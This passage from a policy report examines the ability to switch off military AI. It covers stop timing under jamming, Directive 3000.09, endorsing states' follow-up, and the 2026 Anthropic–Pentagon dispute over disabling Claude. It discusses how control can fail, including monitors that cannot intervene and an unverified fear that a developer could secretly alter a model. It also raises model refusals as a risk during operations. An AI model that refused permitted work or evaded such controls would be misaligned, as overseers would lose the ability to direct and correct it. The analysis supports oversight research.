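According to Reuters' description, a stop command did not prevent the harm in either accident. In July one boat had already stalled, and nothing stopped the other before the collision. The accident with the towed boat is perhaps more worrying, because people towing a boat normally assume its engine will stay off. Deactivation therefore has to include a way to confirm that a machine is off and will stay off. The Hornet case involved a similar problem, because the officer who ordered the launchers ready needed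 to know which mode the software was in.

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, afterwards indefinitely suspended a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies supplying the autonomy software. Suspending a contract is also a response to unintended behavior, but it works over weeks, so it protects people from later accidents and not from one already under way.

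### The time a stop needs

A human operator can prevent harm only if four steps together take less time than the harm itself. The operator has to notice the problem (N), decide what to do (D) and send the command (S), and the machine has to react (R). If the harm would come H seconds after the unintended behavior begins, stopping works when

N + D + S + R < H.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. An armed drone flies at 30 metres per second and turns towards the wrong vehicle from 900 metres away, so H is 30 seconds. The operator takes 8 seconds to notice and 5 to decide, the command takes 1 second to arrive, and the drone takes 3 to turn away. That makes 17 seconds, which leaves 13 to spare. The drone covers 510 metres in 17 seconds, so if the error begins closer than that, the same operator, reacting just as quickly, will be too late.

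If an enemy jams the radio link, S becomes as long as the jamming lasts, and even a perfectly attentive operator cannot stop the drone during that time. The drone therefore needs a stopping rule on board. A common kind works like a dead man's handle on a train. The control station sends a short signal every second or so, and the drone breaks off if it receives no signal for a set time. The table assumes that jamming begins at the moment of the error.

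| Illustrative case | Time needed to stop | Time before harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link works, error at 900 m | 17 s | 30 s | Stops with 13 s left |
| Link works, error at 450 m | 17 s | 15 s | 2 s too late |
| Link jammed, no rule on board | No command arrives | 30 s | Hits the vehicle |
| Link jammed, breaks off after 5 s of silence | 8 s | 30 s | Stops with 22 s left |
| Link jammed, breaks off after 30 s of silence | 33 s | 30 s | 3 s too late |

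A short limit looks better in the table, but it makes the drones easier to defeat. An enemy could stop every attack by jamming each drone for five seconds, and a hill or a storm might interrupt the signal for just as long. Armies want autonomy in drones partly so that they can keep attacking through jamming. A drone built to do this is designed to operate for a period when nobody can call it back, so its owner has to rely on decisions made before launch.

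Those decisions can include a time limit and a geographic boundary. The time limit is more reliable because a clock needs no outside signal. Jammers often block satellite navigation together with the radio link, and a drone without satellite navigation may be unable to detect that it has crossed a boundary.

The averages in such a sum can also mislead, because an operator who usually notices an error in 8 seconds will sometimes take 25, and a safeguard has to work then too. Watching more machines can also add delay. Someone who watches ten drones in turn, for three seconds each, may go 27 seconds without looking at a particular one. In the first case in the table, that would leave three seconds for everything else.

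The Patriot cases fit the same condition. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, but N was in effect longer because nothing on the screen or the radio revealed the error. On 2 April, the standby order prevented any launch while it was in force, but readying the launchers cut the time available to seconds.

### When stopping does harm

Shutting down a weapon can also endanger people. The Defense Science Board task force found that Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, and it was confident that eight of those engagements succeeded. If commanders had shut down every battery after the Tornado shootdown, they would have protected aircraft but exposed soldiers and towns on the ground. Nobody can know whether more people would have died, because that depends on where the missiles would have landed, so shutting down the batteries was not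 clearly the safer choice.

Cutting the power can be dangerous even when nobody is attacking. Without air resistance, a drone that loses power 100 metres above a street would hit the ground after about four and a half seconds, at roughly 160 kilometres an hour. The boat that stalled off California became an obstacle that the other boat failed to avoid.

Engineers therefore speak of a safe state, the condition a machine should enter when something goes wrong. For a drone this may be a slow descent over empty ground with the warhead disarmed, and for a boat a slow course away from other traffic. An air-defence battery under attack may have no fully safe state, so its least bad option may be semi-automatic mode, with launchers ready and a better check on what each track is. Measure J allows all of these, but each government has to work out the safe state for itself.

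### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) gives American weapons designers more specific instructions. It is an internal order to the armed forces and the Department's agencies, and it took effect on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the first draft of the Declaration. It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...".

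The directive requires weapons to finish an attack within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". Termination is an on-board rule that works without a radio link, while obtaining input is useful only when someone can respond. The requirement applies to each engagement separately, so a battery can break off one attack and stay in service against the next.

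The rule depends on the weapon detecting that it has exceeded its limits. A Patriot firing at a misclassified Tornado a few kilometres away would be well within any reasonable limit of time or place. For such errors, the directive relies mainly on testing, training and what the operator can see.

The directive also requires a control interface that trained operators can readily understand. It must give "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions". The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already contained the same phrase about procedures. The phrase covers individual functions, such as automatic firing, and the Patriot crews needed a clear procedure for turning off that one function before 2 April. Status feedback would have mattered just as much if it had reached both the officer giving the order and the crew in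 the van.

For weapons that use AI, the directive repeats the Pentagon's 2020 "governable" principle, including the word "will". It therefore instructs American programme managers more firmly than measure J instructs endorsing states. But the instruction applies only within one government department, which can rewrite it.

#### Time, jamming and intention

The directive comes close to the timing condition in its definition of an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon. Operators of such a weapon must be able to step in and end an engagement, including when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is a better standard than the ability to switch the weapon off, because a switch that works too late does not meet it. But the standard defines only one class of weapon. Autonomous weapons outside that class can go into service if senior officials approve them, and the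 directive does not require every weapon to have an operator who can intervene in time.

The directive defines failure broadly, to include jamming, degraded communications, enemy deception, coding errors and human mistakes, so designers have to plan for a jammed link. The 2012 edition also gave engineers a direct rule for jamming by requiring that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not pick new targets by themselves if they lost communications. The 2023 edition omits this sentence. The omission may make little practical difference, because a weapon designed to pick its own targets after losing its link would count as autonomous under the newer definitions and face the rules for autonomous weapons.

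The directive also specifies whose intention counts, which measure J does not. It defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend" to target, including unacceptable harm to others nearby, so the engineers' intention does not matter. Both Patriot shootdowns would clearly qualify. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado meant to fire at the track on their screen, but they did not mean to attack a British aircraft.

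The U.S. Department of Defense explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while carrying out the mission, not reducing risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets". Under the directive, a weapon that always stops is thus useless, but the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level.

#### Testing and review

Testing must be realistic, against opponents who adapt. It must also include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which appears when the parts work together and which nobody predicted from the parts alone. After the first operational tests, any further change to the system requires new tests to confirm that critical safety features still work.

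One technical passage in the directive is particularly relevant to the Hornet. It requires testers to examine each new or revised operating state of a weapon. If engineers change the state transition matrix, a table of how the system can move from one state to another, the whole system may need testing again. Going from standby to ready with the software in automatic mode is one such transition. Testing it would have shown that the weapon could fire at once, even if tests of each setting alone had found nothing wrong. But the commanders in 2003 changed their procedures during the war, and a rule about changes to a weapon's design might not have applied to that change.

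Before most autonomous weapons enter formal development, three senior officials must verify, among other things, that the design can end engagements as required. In a second review before fielding, officials check the procedures for deactivating functions, the arrangements for monitoring changes in use, and whether programmers can alter the system quickly enough to correct unintended behavior found later. Reprogramming is a useful addition to deactivation because it lets an army fix a weapon and return it to service, instead of choosing between a faulty weapon and none.

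The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against missiles and other equipment in very fast or very large attacks. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, guarding a base against ballistic missiles, appears to qualify. The exemption is reasonable in that such defences have existed for decades and people under missile attack need a quick response, but it covers the setting in which the 2003 failures took place. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements on design, testing and deactivation. Those requirements also apply when the deputy defense secretary waives the senior review for an urgent military need.

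The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to a drone boat without weapons. Measure J does, because it covers any military AI. In a critique with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency either, although the agency has flown armed drones. The two organisations asked the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and to limit its use of waivers. Their concern is reasonable, because outsiders usually cannot see whether a given weapon meets the published rule about deactivation.

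### The revision due in September 2026

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, said the update might radically change the American approach. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, noted that the order put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The previous revision, in 2023, came more than ten years after the 2012 edition. Scharre (2023), who had led the working group behind the 2012 edition, described the 2023 text in a commentary as the first major update since then.

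No revised directive was publicly known by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished a text that it has not released. Federal law requires the defense secretary to tell the congressional defense committees about any change within 30 days, but that does not oblige him to publish it. Until a new text appears, the January 2023 edition is the only basis for judging what American weapons must be able to do.

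In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the new doctrine anticipates a shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", so the doctrine describes a possible future rather than a practice the Pentagon admits to now.

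When a person has to start each attack, a distracted or doubtful operator delays it. If the person only monitored attacks that the system started, the same operator would let them go ahead, as in the Patriot's automatic mode. The safeguard in measure J would then depend on the timing condition in every engagement, and a revised directive that permitted such systems would need stricter requirements for how quickly operators can notice and stop an error.

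CSIS also argues for treating the whole chain of software, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Present definitions centre on the weapon that selects and engages targets. But a wrong classification can begin much earlier, in software that only proposes targets, and by the time it reaches the weapon, the operator may have no independent information to check it against. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had this problem with a single battery, and a longer chain could make the source of a mistake harder to find.

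Some programmes also appear not to have settled who will watch for unintended behaviour. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials who were each building a military AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, although that is when monitoring is easiest to design.

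The number of unmanned weapons is set to grow. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new headquarters to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together, with initial operations due by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission includes building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Unless the Pentagon adds operators at the same rate, each operator will have more machines to watch and less time to notice when one goes wrong.

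## What endorsing states have done to carry it out

The United States had its own rules on stopping weapons before it launched the Declaration, so its weapons programmes are poor evidence of what the Declaration has changed. The actions of other governments are better evidence. It is fairly clear how many have endorsed the text and how they organised the follow-up. There is much less public evidence of what they have done about measure J, although each promised to release "appropriate information" on implementation.

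### Who has endorsed it

The latest official count, from March 2025, is 58 endorsing states, less than a third of the UN's membership. The United States gave this figure in a submission to the UN secretary-general, who was collecting governments' views on military AI. The total rose from 47 in late November 2023 to 51 in January 2024, as Pentagon official Michael Horowitz announced in DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024). It reached 54 by March 2024, and only four more states joined over the following year.

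The endorsing states include several countries with advanced AI industries. Wang, reporting for the *South China Morning Post*, listed Australia, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and South Korea. Depp also mentions Libya and the Dominican Republic, which are not leading military users of AI.

China, Russia, India and Israel had not endorsed the Declaration in November 2023. Wang noted China's absence at the time, and the other three do not appear in the State Department's launch statement. The American submission of 2025 gives a number without names, so it does not settle whether any of the four joined later. What they have done in other forums makes it seem unlikely:

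- **China** supported the call to action at The Hague in 2023 but declined to join the "Blueprint for Action" at the Seoul summit in 2024.
- **Russia** received no invitation to Seoul because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to Palayer and Bruun (2025) in an earlier edition of the Stockholm institute's yearbook. At UN talks in June 2026, its representative adamantly opposed any binding measures on military AI, as Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports.
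- **India** also declined the Seoul document. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons it had reservations about "context-appropriate human control and judgment", a compromise phrase that most states there accept.
- **Israel** declined the Seoul document, shared India's reservations in Geneva, and voted against a UN resolution on military AI in December 2025.

These absences matter most for the Defense Innovation Board's long-standing concern about rapid escalation between opposing systems. If only one side can halt its system, the other side's may keep escalating.

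### The plenary and its working groups

On 19 and 20 March 2024 the State Department hosted the first plenary meeting of endorsing states near Washington. The law firm Akin Gump's note *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) counted 161 participants from 60 countries. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reports that 46 of those countries had endorsed the Declaration and 14 came as observers. Eight of the 54 endorsing states therefore did not attend.

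The plenary set up three working groups, which divided nearly all of the measures between them.

| Working group | Led by | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Well-defined uses (H), testing (I), safeguards (J) |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Appropriate care (E), auditable documentation (F), training (G) |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal review (B), senior officials (C), unintended bias (D) |

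Grouping measure J with H and I made sense because they supply its baseline. Madeline Mortelmans, the acting assistant secretary of defense for strategy, told Breaking Defense that the United States took on these technical measures because it had a comparative advantage in them. With the United States responsible for these measures, work on deactivation depended more than the rest on continued American interest.

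Breaking Defense described the safeguards under measure J as including, if necessary, a kill switch that humans could use. Measure J does not require a kill switch, or that a human operate the safeguard. The assurance group could usefully have discussed this difference and identified the systems for which a human-operated switch is the only appropriate safeguard.

Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, explained to the same outlet why even measure H is easy to get wrong. She gave the civilian example of courts fining lawyers who had used ChatGPT to write briefs that cited invented cases. A chatbot that produces plausible text had seemed suitable for a task that needed true statements. She thought a similar mistake in a military setting could be catastrophic.

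Much of the agenda came from the Pentagon, including its 2020 ethical principles and its Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide for officials. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the toolkit's chief architect, presented it to delegates. A few days later, he said the next task was to move from high-level principles to tests and metrics that a state could use to show it follows them. For measure J, a metric might be the share of trials in which an operator notices a planted error and stops the system before it does harm. A state could report that figure for a whole class of drones without revealing how the drones work.

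The working groups had a year to gather views before a second plenary, planned for 2025 at a location not yet chosen. No such meeting is publicly known to have taken place. Bruun and colleagues, who surveyed international work on military AI during 2025, list the Declaration among existing initiatives but report no activity under it.

### What they have released

The assurance group does not appear to have published anything on safeguards or deactivation, though it may still have done useful work. Stewart valued the process because governments could discuss their difficulties in private, and an army is more likely to admit privately that its off switch failed. But outsiders cannot tell whether the group's private work is productive or has stopped.

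Endorsing states promoted the Declaration at a side event at the UN. UN Web TV's description of the event mentions expert exchanges, shared best practices and "capacity-building activities", which means helping states with less expertise to build more. The description contains no examples and nothing specific to safeguards.

Most of the available information is national policy. The United States has published Directive 3000.09 and its toolkit, and told the UN that publishing such policies encourages other states to act responsibly. The directive and toolkit are useful to a foreign defence ministry writing its own rules. But neither resulted from the Declaration, and both describe what American officials should do rather than what they have done.

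The secretary-general's report of June 2025 collected submissions from 31 UN member states. According to Bruun and colleagues, the proposals in it included well-defined uses, clear operational boundaries, and measures to prevent unintended consequences and malfunctions. These proposals resemble measures H and J, which suggests that this language has become common. But the secretary-general had asked for views on opportunities and challenges, so governments could answer in full without reporting whether they had changed any weapons.

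Each government decides for itself what counts as "appropriate information", just as it does for the "appropriate safeguards" in measure J. Some of the relevant facts are sensitive, because an enemy who knows that a drone lands after five seconds without a signal knows how to bring it down. A ministry could disclose much less sensitive facts, such as who has authority to order a stop, whether crews practise it, and whether testers check the function again after each software update.

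### National rules in Britain and Japan

Two endorsing states have issued their own rules since the Declaration. In November 2024, Britain's defence ministry published Joint Service Publication 936, an internal directive on dependable AI. It covers AI throughout its lifecycle and makes designated senior officers responsible for how their part of the ministry applies the directive. In June 2025, Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines for research and development on equipment that uses AI. The guidelines classify projects by risk and require a legal and policy review and a technical review for high-risk ones.

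Since 2022, British policy has required human involvement, appropriate to the context, in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Japan has ruled out developing fully autonomous lethal weapons. These commitments concern the decision to attack, and neither in itself requires a way to deactivate the weapon, since a person could approve every target and still be unable to call back a missile after launch.

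The checks take place largely inside the two ministries. This is consistent with the Declaration, since measure F calls only for a state's own defence personnel to be able to audit a system. However, other endorsing states must rely on each ministry's description of its own work.

As a member of NATO, Britain is also committed to the alliance's governability principle, which is firmer than measure J. Many other endorsing states are in NATO, so the Declaration added little for them on this point. It could make more difference in Japan, Singapore or Bahrain, which are outside the alliance.

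Endorsing states also disagree about how much human control the law already requires. In the Geneva talks, Austria argued that the law of armed conflict implicitly requires human control and judgment. The United States regarded them as useful guidance for complying with the law, but not as legal duties. Germany and Britain opposed a general rule confining autonomous weapons to areas without civilians, because they thought that lawful use depends on the context. Austria and the United States both endorsed measure J and each led a working group, even though they disagreed about whether a weapon that nobody can control is already unlawful.

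### The American position since January 2025

As far as is known, the United States has not publicly withdrawn from the Declaration. Its clearest statement of support since the change of administration in January 2025 is its submission to the secretary-general, which gave the count of 58 endorsing states. The submission describes the Declaration as a forum the United States created for governments to discuss practical steps, and calls the ten measures "foundational".

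The submission gives training, well-defined uses and testing as examples of those measures, but does not mention measure J. Elsewhere, it lists deactivation among AI's humanitarian benefits, because AI could enable weapons to destroy or deactivate themselves, but it does not discuss how to stop the AI itself.

The same document promises to resist new restrictions. It criticises "meaningful human control" as a vague standard that could prohibit systems armies have used for decades, and it opposes any new regulatory process at the UN. These views are compatible with supporting the Declaration, whose drafters chose a voluntary text partly to avoid such restrictions.

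Official US statements from later in 2025 no longer mention the Declaration. The *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (27 October 2025) claimed that the United States set the "global gold standard" for responsible military AI and rejected international control of the technology. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records that the United States also voted that autumn against a UN resolution on military AI, having voted for its predecessor in 2024. In its *Explanation of vote*, the government objected to "centralized control" over AI and over American forces, but welcomed engagement with other nations outside the UN. The Declaration is an example of such engagement, so its absence from the explanation is noticeable.

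In its late 2025 explanation, the U.S. government did take credit for the Pentagon's ethical principles, the fifth of which requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system. Measure J derives from that principle. The government's public support for it gives some reason to expect American practice to continue, but other endorsing states cannot infer from it whether the United States will keep working with them.

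The resolution only arranged three days of informal talks. The General Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to five, and the other four opponents were Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Its co-sponsors included Canada, Portugal and Austria, which had led working groups under the Declaration. According to Klare, the United States did not attend the talks in Geneva in June 2026. It had also declined to endorse the document from the A Coruña summit that February.

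In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, written just after that summit, Horowitz and Kahn conclude that the United States is stepping back from leadership. They suggest that the summits take over some of the capacity-building "previously done" under the Declaration. That wording deserves some weight because Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who announced the count of 51. On this evidence, the United States still formally adheres to the Declaration but has stopped promoting it, and the forum has lost most of its momentum.

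### Whether voluntary commitments change practice

Mortelmans argued in 2024 that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper" because the aim was to build states' ability to meet its standards. Horowitz and Kahn make a similar case for voluntary cooperation in general. They argue that armed forces want AI that works and will adopt it with or without a treaty, and that unless governments share what they learn, they will rely on haphazard policies or none and repeat each other's mistakes. Depp regarded the Declaration as a blueprint for a growing consensus, although it is neither a treaty nor a detailed set of rules.

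This argument is fairly convincing for a safeguard against malfunction. No commander wants a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle, so a state gains from a working stop function even if its enemies have none. A smaller army may lack only the knowledge to build or test one, so a foreign toolkit or training course could change what it does. The argument is weaker where the ability to stop is a military disadvantage, as it is for drones meant to attack despite jamming.

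Critics doubt that states will restrain themselves in such cases. The Dutch defence minister called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma" at A Coruña, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, all sides would be better off if they all showed restraint, but each fears losing out if it does so alone. Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run *Beijing Daily*, argued that secrecy, weak verification and free-riding undermine such commitments, as Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* recounts. Jin was mainly criticising the United States, but China had also refused to sign, so his point about free-riding applies to both.

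Measure J is especially hard to verify because the ability to stop a drone may consist of a few lines of code that an engineer can remove in an afternoon. Foreign inspectors can count missiles or look for a warhead, but no state has agreed to let them read its weapons software, so a treaty would not automatically solve the problem.

There is too little evidence to decide between the two views. Japan issued its guidelines and Britain its directive after endorsing the Declaration, but both governments were already working on military AI and might have written the same rules anyway. The evidence would be stronger if a state that had no rules before endorsing then added a stop function to a weapon after advice from the assurance group, but no government has publicly described such a case. The Government Accountability Office's small survey of Pentagon projects suggests that even clear national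 rules do not guarantee compliance.

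## Commercial frontier models in the US military: who can switch them off

Measure J covers a commercial frontier model as soon as an armed force uses it. The Declaration's definition of AI includes applications whose tasks remain "purely in the digital realm", so a model that only reads reports and writes text counts as a military AI capability. But the measure's wording suits a machine with one purpose and one owner, while a frontier model is used for many tasks and the company that trained it may still control updates and access. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, argued in two courts over whether the company could disable the model the Pentagon was using. In June of that year President Trump issued a rule on who may hold the power to disable it.

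The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used "Claude Gov", a set of models for national security customers, which it accessed through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Other suppliers followed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* mentions agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their products on classified military networks.

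### Where measure J fits badly

The "explicit, well-defined uses" in measure H are the baseline for recognising unintended behavior, but a frontier model has no short list of uses. The same model may summarise intercepted messages and write code for a supply database. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that a similar clause be added to every Pentagon contract for AI services. Such a clause limits the model to lawful uses but doesn't specify what it is for, so a model that invents a sentence in an intelligence summary doesn't breach that limit.

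The Pentagon could solve much of this by defining uses for each application instead of for the model. "Summarise maintenance logs for an engineer to check" is narrow enough to test, and a summary that leaves out a cracked rotor blade is plainly unintended. An "all lawful uses" clause does not prevent officials from writing such definitions. Defining uses is harder when staff can type any request into a chat window, or when an agent chooses its own steps, because nobody can list those uses beforehand.

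Refusals are harder to classify as intended or unintended. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix this. A developer may train a model to decline certain requests, so a refusal can be what the developer intended but still a failure for the user. Measure J doesn't specify whose intention counts, which matters more when the engineers work for a company with its own aims.

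Repair is also slower than for most software. The California court found it undisputed that a deployed Claude model is static, meaning that it does not change by itself. Anthropic cannot patch it either. The company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies then test before approving it. One advantage is that the model in service is the one the testers examined. But if operators discover dangerous behavior, they can only restrict what the model does, return to an older model or switch it off while they wait for a replacement.

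Switching off can mean several things for a model that serves many tasks at once.

| What operators stop | What this halts | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| One task or conversation | The work in progress | The same fault in other tasks |
| An agent's access to one tool, such as a targeting database | Its actions through that tool | Its actions through other tools |
| One application | Everything that application does | Other applications built on the same model |
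| The model on every network | All work that depends on it | Plans and messages that people have already received |

Ending a task or withdrawing a tool disengages the model, while shutting down an application or the whole model deactivates it. If the fault is in one application, a narrow stop may be enough. If the model itself is faulty, a narrow stop leaves it running everywhere else, while a complete stop also halts the tasks it was performing correctly.

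The removal of Anthropic's products from the US government in 2026 gives some idea of how disruptive a complete stop can be. When the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the products on 27 February, the government's personnel office blocked access at once, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. On 5 March, however, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove the products from all systems and networks. Trade associations told the California court that contractors were having to re-engineer what they sold to the government. The orders arose from a contract dispute, not a fault, and a commander facing a dangerous fault could presumably cut access much faster. Even so, the military will hesitate to switch off a model during a war if replacing it takes six months.

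### The limits Anthropic wanted

By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military customers already permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. When the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove all limits, the company dropped most of the others but kept these two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He did not think Claude could yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. His argument about weapons is close to the reasoning behind measure H because he based it on the company's knowledge of the model's "capabilities, edge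 cases, and failure modes". His argument about surveillance is mostly about democratic values and would still apply if the model were perfectly reliable.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and had no technical way to prevent a forbidden use. In the commercial version, the company's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a weaker monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Because the scores rate what users ask for, they would also be of limited help in detecting that the model itself was behaving in unintended ways.

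Michael also objected that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. He described this as a demand for a role in approving operations. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage limits. Still, an officer would understandably not want to call a supplier for permission during an attack.

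On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" or be designated a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day the president told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March the government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and on 9 March the company challenged the designations in two courts.

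### What each side said about disabling Claude

The government's written justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael. He warned that Anthropic could "disable its technology", or change how the model behaved in the middle of a military operation, if the company felt its limits had been crossed. In a court declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation.

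Anthropic replied with declarations from two senior staff, who said the company hands the finished model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors. After that, Anthropic cannot read the prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. The government produced no evidence to the contrary and eventually dropped the claim.

Anthropic therefore could not switch Claude Gov off, and had no technical means of exercising the veto that much of the public argument was about. If the model had started to do something dangerous, the Pentagon and the companies running its networks would have had to stop it.

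The government then relied on a different concern, that Anthropic might secretly change a future model before delivering it. This is harder to dismiss, because tests of a frontier model can miss such a change, but the same is true of every supplier's models. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its case came to depend on whether it could trust Anthropic.

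Suppliers can switch off a model when they run it themselves. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department put two newer Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, under export controls. According to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis that draws on press reports, Anthropic then disabled access to both models worldwide. The shutdown served government policy and took far less time than the Pentagon expected to need to remove Claude from its own networks. According to the same analysis, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, kept using an earlier restricted version of Mythos.

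### Two rulings and a pending petition

The California court ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. The law behind the designation in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. The judge held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She pointed out that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written "we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new contract.

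The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers manipulation by "any person". The majority concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company has no access to the model afterwards (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to send updates.

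The Pentagon also feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority thought this reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). For the majority, it was enough that Claude could pose a risk, whatever its developer intended. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, said, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. His remark describes unintended behavior quite well, although the court was deciding whether the government could exclude a supplier, not how to stop a faulty model.

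The two rulings are closer on the facts about switching off than their outcomes suggest, because the government had given up its claim that Anthropic could control the deployed model before either ruling. They differ mainly on what the two laws require. The D.C. Circuit's view of training has some merit, because a model trained to decline certain orders contains something like a partial off switch that no commander controls. But lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer doubt that the reasoning has a limit. They ask whether a cloud company would also be a supply chain risk if it said it would cut off service over unpaid bills.

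On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. No decision on the petition was known by then.

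The California court's permanent injunction blocks one designation, but the other remains in force, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic out of its contracts, and it had set a 30 September deadline for ending all activities involving the company. Many agencies elsewhere in the government were still using Claude in some form in September, according to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026).

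### What Memorandum 11 requires

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), or Memorandum 11, issued on 5 June, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 and also set general rules for AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. They must assure that all AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed".

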